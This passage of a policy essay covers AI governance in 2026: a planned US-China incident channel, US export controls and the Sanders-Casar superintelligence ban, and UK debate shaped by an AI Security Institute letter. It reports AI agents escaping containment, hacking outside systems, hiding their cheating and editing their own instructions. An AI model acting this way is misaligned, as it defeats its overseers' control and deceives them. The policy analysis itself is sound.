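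The two governments made these commitments in separate statements, not in a treaty. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement, and argued for regular talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

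However, the contacts depend on the trade talks. Negotiators who handle tariffs, chips and AI incidents together can offer progress on one in exchange for concessions on another, and a dispute over tariffs could halt the AI talks just when a warning was needed. The trade truce that the leaders extended in September was to last only two more months.

### What an incident channel would have to do

Neither government explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Berkowitz noted that some people compared it to the Cold War hotline. That line let leaders explain what their own forces were doing, and each leader could order those forces to stop. A government reporting an escaped AI model may be unable to stop it, so a useful warning would need technical detail, such as which servers the model was using and how it had got past its restrictions.

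That detail is also valuable to a rival. An American official who described the escape would reveal something about the model's abilities and the weaknesses in American networks, and a Chinese official would face the same problem. Each would be tempted to wait until the harm was too large to hide. A government can also pass on only what its developers tell it, and they may withhold details to protect their reputations.

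In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person close to the Chinese side who said that time had been short in September and that specific questions would wait until November. The account said the Chinese and US governments should decide which behaviour counted as a serious loss of control. They would then need to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen to a side that failed to report.

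The definition of loss of control would determine how often the channel was used. Under the International AI Safety Report's narrow definition, the first message might come too late to help, while the UN panel's wider one would cover many smaller failures. A graded scale, with brief notices for minor cases and urgent calls for grave ones, would avoid the need to choose between them. Yuyuan Tantian also proposed grading risks, and quoted the California state senator Jerry McNerney as saying that his state could try cooperating with China before Washington did. California's law would be an odd template for that cooperation, since developers can often avoid reporting that a model has escaped.

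### The November follow-up

In New York on November 10, Bessent set out an agenda for the dialogue that covered how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also wanted a channel through which either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

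Agreement between China and the United States on assessing models before deployment may be shallow, because the two sides could run different tests. Chinese regulators already require an assessment before many public launches, but they mainly check what a model will say about politics. American officials are more likely to use the term for tests of hacking or weapons capabilities.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and repeated that it must always remain under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also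 warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes him as opposing global rules. He was willing to talk to China about AI, so long as the talks did not produce limits on American companies.

Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) contains two different promises. The first is that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The second is that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would still allow it to do so in smaller ones. The Chinese account that Xiong edited mentions neither promise. Biden and Xi had agreed in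 November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so a promise about all major operations would go further.

Even the broader promise would do little about loss of control as the Safety Report defines it. A general who approves every strike may still be relying on a model that gives misleading advice. The promise also covers only military decisions, so it would not apply to a model that escapes from a company's laboratory.

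The AI dialogue had produced no announced result by the time the leaders left Shenzhen. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. In it, Gilad Abiri, who draws on the same rivalry to criticize deregulation, urged the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system.

Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement on export controls. Bessent, whose department was negotiating with China about shared risks, said that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in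 cyberattacks.

### Whether Beijing means it

Xi's words about human control may express real concern, and the best evidence is in documents that few foreigners read. A Chinese standards committee raised concerns about self-replication in technical guidance for the country's engineers. China would not need such guidance just to win foreign approval. Xi also raised the risks with the Politburo, which he did not need to impress. Chinese scientists have made the same argument abroad. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches in Beijing, joined Bengio and Hinton in a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. After the Washington summit, analysts pointed out to ABC News that extinction would kill everyone in China too.

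The Chinese government has placed few burdens on developers to address loss of control, which is evidence against the view that its concern is sincere. Officials quickly imposed detailed duties on political content in 2023, but they have not required any company to prove that it can shut down its most capable model. A sincere government might still hold back because it thinks Chinese models are not yet dangerous enough, or because it fears falling further behind the United States. Both explanations are plausible, and American officials give similar ones for their own restraint.

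A bid for influence explains the international proposals better. Xi launched the 2023 initiative before an audience of developing countries, and its promise of equal rights to AI appeals to governments that worry more about being left out than about extinction. The proposed cooperation organisation would be based in Shanghai. At the city's AI conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026), and Chinese commentators claimed that the US had sought talks because it feared China was getting ahead. Because Trump rejects global rules, Xi can look like the responsible leader by calling for human control, and he gives up almost nothing by doing so.

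But a desire for influence doesn't explain the incident channel well, because the channel is bilateral and mostly out of public view. A government interested only in its image would have gained more from another declaration. If the channel ever works as Yuyuan Tantian described, China will have to tell its main rival about embarrassing failures and will face consequences if it stays silent.

The domestic reading starts from the Party's ranking of dangers. Since 2014 Xi has taught that political security, which above all means the Party's hold on power, is the foundation of national security. The binding rules of 2023 follow that ranking. To a Chinese censor, an AI system that tells millions of people the wrong thing about the Party is in a sense out of control, even if it obeys its developer perfectly. Some officials will interpret Xi's statement that AI must remain under human control as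 an instruction to keep it under Party control.

This reading does not explain everything either, because a government can censor AI without worrying about models that copy themselves or seize resources. The censorship system could also help with those dangers, since regulators who already register algorithms and assess models before launch could add tests for deception and self-replication more easily than a government starting from nothing. They would also need authority over models that companies use only internally, which the 2023 rules do not cover.

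Domestic control, international influence and genuine concern about loss of control can all motivate Chinese policy at once, and different officials probably weigh them differently. Domestic control explains most of what Chinese law requires, and the search for influence explains much of what Chinese diplomats propose. Genuine concern is the simplest explanation for the technical warnings about loss of control. The other two motives don't show that this concern is a pretence, because governments often respond to real dangers in ways that also serve their own interests.

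For an American official deciding whether to race, Xi's motives matter less than what his words reveal about China's future conduct. Suppose, with invented figures, that the official thinks China 70 percent likely to race for superintelligence. A China that meant to hold back would certainly call for human control, but a China that meant to race would do so 90 percent of the time, because the words are cheap. After hearing them, the official should lower the estimate only to

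(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 68 percent.

Now suppose that China promptly reported a serious escape by one of its own models. If a racing China would do this 20 percent of the time and a restrained one 70 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to

(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 40 percent.

In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to race, holding back was the better choice if the rival was less than 60 percent likely to race. Xi's speeches alone would leave the American official's estimate of the chance that China races above 60 percent, but a single honest report through the new channel would bring it below. Chinese officials can reason about the United States in the same way, and even in words, Trump has given them less encouragement than Xi has given Washington.

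## The United States in 2026: security powers, voluntary commitments and a bill to ban superintelligence

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global limits on AI, but five months earlier his officials had made an American company withdraw its two most capable models. Like Biden in 2023, they relied on a security power because Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. By September, several members of Congress wanted to write one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest version, a permanent ban on superintelligence.

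### Early access and export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which created a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work together on software flaws. The order also called for a framework under which officials would review frontier models. The framework can give the government up to 30 days of early access to a new model, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026).

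Companies were free to decline. Trump's order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that he could not lawfully have imposed a permit system anyway, since he invoked no statute that would support it and Congress had not passed a new law.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version that Anthropic had opened to the public. Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not easily tell which of its online customers were foreign. Mythos later came back in a limited form with added safeguards.

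OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On June 26 it instead released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that officials had asked for this. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

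Adam Conner, who works at a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare. Under a licensing system, a company may not sell a product until the state approves it. Conner sets out his reasoning more fully in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step in 2026 created such a system, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

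Commentators on the right agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted that the June order would work as compulsory approval, and treated the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The argument depends on why OpenAI complied, and the company said it was choosing the best way to work with the administration. One forced withdrawal and one request are also little evidence. But OpenAI had seen a competitor forced to withdraw its best models two weeks earlier, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order.

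Officials justified these steps on grounds of cybersecurity and national security, so they did not need to claim that AI might escape human control or kill everyone. In securitization theory's terms, they were protecting the American state and its computer networks, and they could take the exceptional measure without first getting a public audience to accept it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the model frightened officials much and suspects that they were punishing Anthropic, which had tried to limit how the armed forces could use its Claude models. It calls the outcome the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

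Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this suspicion is right, because the administration has kept its framework secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release any information about it. Conner lists basic unanswered questions, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing would matter a great deal to Britain's AISI, which depends on voluntary access from companies.

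The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to leaving the power with one person, because a president could secretly give the newest models to one party before an election, or hold back a company's model while a favoured competitor launched its own. The Center wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

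RANE warned that these measures could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, the same objection Trump's officials had made to Biden's much milder reporting rules.

### The warnings of September

That summer, OpenAI gave Congress a concrete case of AI loss of control when it lost control of its agents. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than a thousand agents escaped containment and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar hacks by their own systems, Gizmodo reported. In early August, Casar led a group of House Democrats who wanted to question the companies' executives at a hearing.

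In July OpenAI and Anthropic had already sought governments' help by supporting a call for a framework to coordinate a slowdown before risky jumps in capability. Scribner reports that both companies also said they had paused some of their own development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards. Developers can therefore pause for a time without a law, but it is uncertain whether they would do so for long, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to competitors that carry on.

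On September 8, Anthropic researchers warned that rogue superintelligence could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone at no less than "10% within the next decade", which is at least 1 percent a year. In Jones's first model, a yearly risk of 1 percent could justify running the AI for 40 years or for less than five, depending on how people value extra wealth, so people who agreed on the risk could still disagree about what to do.

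Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. He knows Anthropic's models better than most outsiders, but researchers who choose to work on AI safety probably worry more than average. His statement weakens the suspicion that only people with nothing to lose from regulation warn of extinction, since strict limits could cost Anthropic a great deal. A sceptic can still reply that the warning advertises how powerful the company's products are.

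Sanders called on senators to meet and discuss the danger, and hosted a briefing with experts on September 16. He had also attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. He and Casar had announced his bill on September 3, before the companies' warnings that month, but the warnings gave him a better argument for it because he could use them as admissions against the companies' own interest. "If the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", he told reporters, it would be irresponsible to let them build something more advanced.

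Sanders also went further than the evidence when he introduced the bill, saying, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity." Scientists disagree widely about whether it is. On other occasions he compared the danger to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic, which most of humanity would survive. Yet he asked an audience to accept an exceptional measure for humanity's sake, which Guterres, von der Leyen and Sunak had avoided doing in 2023.

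### What the bill would do

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. Employees of several AI companies endorsed it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking personally, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

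The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Sanders and Casar used a looser definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published before the full text. It covered systems that match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so.

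The bill would also ban systems that are not yet superintelligent but have a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get round restrictions and break into computers, to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these traits. The ban would cover models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's law may not.

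The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. This threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. There is no deadline for this, so Congress could make the pause permanent by withholding money, as could a president who was slow to appoint officials. A president who disliked the law could also end the pause quickly by staffing the department with people who would write weak rules.

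After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the company would have to submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public. A scientific board would advise the department, which would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Trump's officials already decide on releases case by case. The bill would govern such decisions by statute and written rules, and extend them to the planning stage.

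Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar modeled these penalties on existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because the prison sentence is for building a forbidden system, courts could impose it before a catastrophe, and the threat of it could deter people. A fine that applied only after a catastrophe might come too late, since the courts might not survive to impose it.

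The new department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors' summary also proposes coordination with allies and export controls. But the domestic ban would not depend on reaching those agreements, so the United States would stop before negotiating with other countries. In 1946 the US government rejected that sequence for the atomic bomb.

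In the earlier hypothetical case, a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model escaped and destroyed $700 million of property. During the pause, the company could not legally have trained the model. After the pause, it would have needed a charter and an approved plan, and it would have broken the law by keeping a model that could escape by hacking. If its managers had ignored test results showing this ability, prosecutors could argue they were reckless. Under California's SB 53, the same company might not have to report the escape.

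### Whether anyone could apply the definitions

A court would need a more precise definition of superintelligence than most people need to tell today's AI from a machine that outthinks everyone at everything. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 intellectual tasks, and the model beats the average adult on 80 and the best specialist on 30. If "human" means an average adult, the model exceeds human performance in most tasks and its developer may go to prison, but if it means the best specialist, the model is legal. A different choice of tasks could also reverse the result, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the official ones.

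Testing whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity is harder still, because nobody can run the experiment. Officials would have to infer the ability from smaller ones, such as hacking, deception and long-term planning. That explains why the sponsors added the precursor traits, which officials can test for. Nuclear law works similarly, since it forbids people to possess certain materials without permission, even if they have not built a bomb. But an inspector can weigh plutonium, whereas whether a test finds a "capacity" to deceive depends on how hard the testers try to bring it out.

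On its own, the phrase "could lead to" would cover almost any improvement in AI, so prosecutors would probably rely on the listed traits. Each trait raises its own difficulties, and the traits also seem to exist already.

| Trait | Sign that existing systems may have it | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's part in the research | How much acceleration is "great" |
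| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Whether success in a test is enough |
| Deceiving people | The same agents tried to hide their cheating | Whether a false answer counts, or only a strategy |
| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | A biosecurity expert said a chatbot explained how to release a superbug | How much more help than a textbook gives |
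| Modifying its own functions | Some agents can edit their own instructions | Whether a change of instructions is a change of function |

The estimate of Anthropic's progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reason magazine points out that courts could argue about whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but that the bill also covers systems that automate research. The bill's sponsors said in September that existing models can do this, so by their description the bill would outlaw models that companies already use.

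Sanders and Casar could accept this, since they think current systems are dangerous, but it is harder to reconcile with how they presented the bill. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. Both sponsors described the halt to advanced AI as temporary, but the prohibition on precursor traits has no end date. Unless developers could remove those traits, the department could lawfully approve few frontier models.

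Vague terms cause fewer problems in an approval system than in criminal law. Under an approval system, an engineer who is unsure whether a model "deceives" can ask the department before release, and officials can publish a test and revise it as they learn. But when the penalty is 20 years in prison, engineers need to know in advance what the law forbids, and American courts can strike down a criminal statute that fails to give fair notice. The sponsors could fix much of this problem by having the department publish a test that defines each trait, and by reserving prison for people who conceal a result or defy an order to stop.

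In November Casar suggested a separate "skinny bill" to block recursive self-improvement until people had better control of the situation. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. A ban on AI that develops its successors with little human involvement would be easy to evade, because a company could have an employee approve each step without understanding it. A ban on all AI assistance in developing AI would be clearer, but it would stop a programmer from using AI to correct a line of code. Legislators would need something in between, such as a limit on how much of the design, testing and approval a system may do before an independent person reviews its work.

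### Opponents and sympathisers

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called the ban a profound mistake. It argued that AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and that these benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative. It wanted safety research to continue alongside the development of more capable systems. This is Sunstein's objection to strong precaution, that halting a technology also harms people.

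Extinction is "speculative" in the sense that nobody has seen anything close to it, but several companies have reported agents that broke into outside systems. Under the Pfizer test, those incidents would more easily support stricter controls on agents than a permanent ban on every system with any of six traits.

ITIF also argued that China would not stop, so a ban would give it an advantage and do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets rules by its own tolerance for risk, which is a good argument against self-regulation but doesn't address the concern about China. Still, ITIF overstates its point. If American companies are well ahead, stopping them would delay the most dangerous systems until others caught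 up, and export controls on chips could lengthen the delay. Whether the delay would be worthwhile depends on how negotiators and safety researchers used it.

The administration opposed a new department on principle. On September 1 and 2, just before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which, according to Forkast, advise against new regulators for AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued that governments should not treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem". Existing agencies may well be able to handle a biased hiring program or a faulty medical device, but none has long experience with software that resists its overseers.

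Some people who share the sponsors' fears also wanted less than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the two sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but thought "a more measured approach" was necessary. He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna also wanted an agreement with China, on basic inspections and safety standards.

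Other members of Congress chose narrower rules. Common Dreams contrasts the ban with the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) surveys several stronger proposals, which would have affected the company in the hypothetical case in different ways.

| Proposal | What it would require | Effect in the hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | federal guidelines for deploying agents, which companies may ignore | none, unless the company chose to follow them |
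| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | a working off switch for the most powerful models | useful before the escape, but probably not for copies on other people's servers |
| Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs | incident reports, and checks by government-assigned testers before release or broad internal use | testers might have found the danger first, if the company planned broad use |
| Senator Mark Kelly | hazard levels for loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons, with safeguards for each | depends on the level that agencies assigned to the model |
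| Sanders and Casar | a ban, a pause and approval before release | the company could not have trained the model during the pause |

Kelly's plan comes closest to solving the problem of definitions, because nobody would have to decide whether a model was superintelligent. Technical and security agencies would have six months to publish containment levels based on what models can do, much as health authorities grade laboratories by the germs they handle. A model that could copy itself would need stronger containment than one that could only write emails. Agencies could still set the levels badly, and unless the highest level amounted to a ban, the plan would not stop companies from building a system that no safeguard could contain.

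### Trump's case against control

Trump spoke at the UN General Assembly the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill and two days before he received Xi at the White House. He repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, adding that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. He did not explain what a country would win or why the loser could not catch up.

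If Trump is right that AI will decide which country dominates, then AI is powerful enough to be extremely dangerous when nobody controls it. His claim therefore supports safeguards at least as well as it supports speed. A large lead also makes it easier to be cautious, as Trump's officials apparently assumed when they held back GPT-5.6.

In the same speech, Trump renamed AI "superintelligence", complaining that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". On September 29 he ordered federal agencies to use the new name, but the order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). A court would apply the definition in the Sanders-Casar bill regardless of the new name, but voters might think the bill would ban all AI.

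On the same day, Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House announced the first deadlines on December 3, saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start up to a month before they have a common standard to check against.

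Even so, an outside audit is more than California's SB 53 requires. The audit's value will depend on whether auditors can see models that the companies use only internally, whether anyone publishes the auditors' findings, and what happens to a company that fails. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors may prefer lenient ones. Biden's reporting rules were narrower, but companies were legally required to follow them.

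The accord's supporters call it "morally binding". Kornbluh, who campaigns for stricter rules, describes it as one of a series of industry promises going back to the Seoul summit of 2024. She points out that the government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for federal oversight of drugs. The comparison is rough, because there are far more drugs than frontier models. But $10 million would not pay for many specialists at the salaries AI companies offer, and officials who cannot test a model themselves must trust its developer or the developer's auditor.

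The accord may have more force than its wording suggests. In June officials showed that they could take a company's best models off the market within days, which gives signatories a reason to keep promises that no statute enforces. That power also makes the system unpredictable. Axios' *AI+ Government* called it a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene case by case without spelling out the rules. Developers who follow every published commitment still cannot know whether officials will let them release their next model. If officials hold a model back, the public cannot tell whether they did so because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

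### The midterm elections

Sanders wanted the danger to become an election issue. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said in September (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Many candidates did talk about AI that autumn, but mostly about other harms. Members of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended that campaigners focus on much the same concerns instead of extinction.

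Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In a national swing this large, most winning Democrats would probably have won whatever they said about AI. The evidence therefore does not fully support Kornbluh's conclusion that voters clearly wanted the government to step in on AI.

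Transformer also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. This may influence legislators more than voters' opinions do, because members of Congress who feared the industry's money now have less reason to. The groups may not have changed any result, since a group can improve its record by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Their record is also weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, because a voter angry about electricity bills may want fewer data centres and have no view on extinction.

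Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Overriding his veto would take two thirds of both houses, so supporters of any bill need many Republican votes. Casar thinks a narrow ban on recursive self-improvement might attract some. Proposals for incident reports and off switches already have Republican sponsors and would require far less agreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

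## Britain in 2026: from refusing a ban to demanding human control

Britain had a similar argument that autumn, though it had much less power over the companies. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and in September his government rejected a bill to ban superintelligence. On November 30 he told MPs that AI was bringing the world to a dangerous tipping point, but he still opposed the ban.

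The government's priority was growth when he took office. Asked in the House of Lords that month about AI legislation, a minister promised a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister said AISI gave the government the best understanding of what new models could do, but did not promise a law on their safety.

### Sobel's bill and the letter to Burnham

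Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on September 8, the same day that Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft of the text, has a purpose clause about preventing such development "within the United Kingdom" and would also create powers to monitor and control the technology.

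Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty, asked Burnham to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists among them politicians from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, along with 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and to build a coalition against what they called a "national and international security threat".

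The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but Burnham accepted part of the signatories' case. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that in the Commons that week he acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI. MPs were asking him about Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of human extinction, a greater danger than the one he acknowledged.

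The bill was due to have its second reading, the first full debate on its principle, on Friday, November 13. Such bills must wait behind others on the few Fridays that Parliament sets aside for backbenchers, and Pinsent Masons notes that they very rarely become law. A government that dislikes one can usually let it run out of time without explaining what it would do instead.

### A committee's case for a different law

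Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses. Six days after he introduced his bill, the committee called for a much broader AI law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its inquiry, which opened in July 2025, drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings.

The committee based its argument on harm that people were already suffering. It had heard about fake sexual images of women and girls, prisoner-profiling software that harmed Black and minority ethnic people most, and systems that marked workers for discipline without good reason. People often do not know that an AI system has affected them, and nobody may be able to explain its decision. Many existing laws apply to AI, but the committee found them patchy and confused, with no single body to coordinate the regulators. It also objected that large developers can pass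 legal liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm.

Its members wanted ministers to ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to risk and set up a new regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a duty of due diligence on developers and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions. In a statement on the report, Sobel asked for a regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement" but also for proportionate rules aimed at the greatest risks.

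This case is much easier to prove than the case for banning superintelligence, because a court can examine a prisoner's profile or a faked photograph. Both could still lead to some of the same law. If developers had to look for foreseeable harm before selling a model, they might have to test whether it evades its overseers, depending on how Parliament defined harm.

Ministers had two months to respond, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments. When Burnham spoke about losing control of AI, his government still owed an answer about discrimination and privacy. Critics who think talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms could cite this as an example. But Sobel pursued both causes in one week, and a government that wanted to avoid burdening business might have delayed its answer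 anyway.

### What AISI measured and what it inferred

Burnham based his November warning on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed him on November 29, and he asked them to publish the letter the next day.

The reported figures come from tests of hacking, not studies of AI research. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. If the length doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in one year and 8 in two. If it doubles every five months, the factors are about 5.3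 and 28.

These figures show rapid progress in a skill that matters for loss of control, since a model that can break into computers has more ways to escape. They are weaker evidence of whether AI can develop its own successors. Hacking and AI research both involve writing code and sticking to a long plan, but researchers must also choose a worthwhile question and judge whether the answer means anything, which is harder to check than whether an attack has worked.

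AISI explained how far that kind of work had gone in its *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter. AI agents at the leading companies write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, and on some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. AISI reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation.

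The letter's main statements, as Woollacott and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) report them, therefore rest on different kinds of support:

| What AISI told Burnham | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The length of cyber tasks that AI can complete was doubling in under five months by February | Measurement |
| AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models | Observation of what companies do now |
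| Self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months" | Projection from that practice |
| Current safety techniques have "significant limitations" | Expert judgement of existing methods |
| There is no reliable evidence that those techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems | A gap in the evidence, which does not show that they will fail |
| AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them | Forecast, which the directors call "highly uncertain" |

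The statement about safety techniques matters most for regulation because it leaves ministers with the uncertainty that the precautionary principle is meant to address. The directors did not report that existing methods would work on much more capable models, which would have made it reasonable for a government to wait, or that they would fail, which would have made a strong case for stopping. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* also says the gap between what AI can do and what protects people from it is "growing fast", and includes loss of control among the risks.

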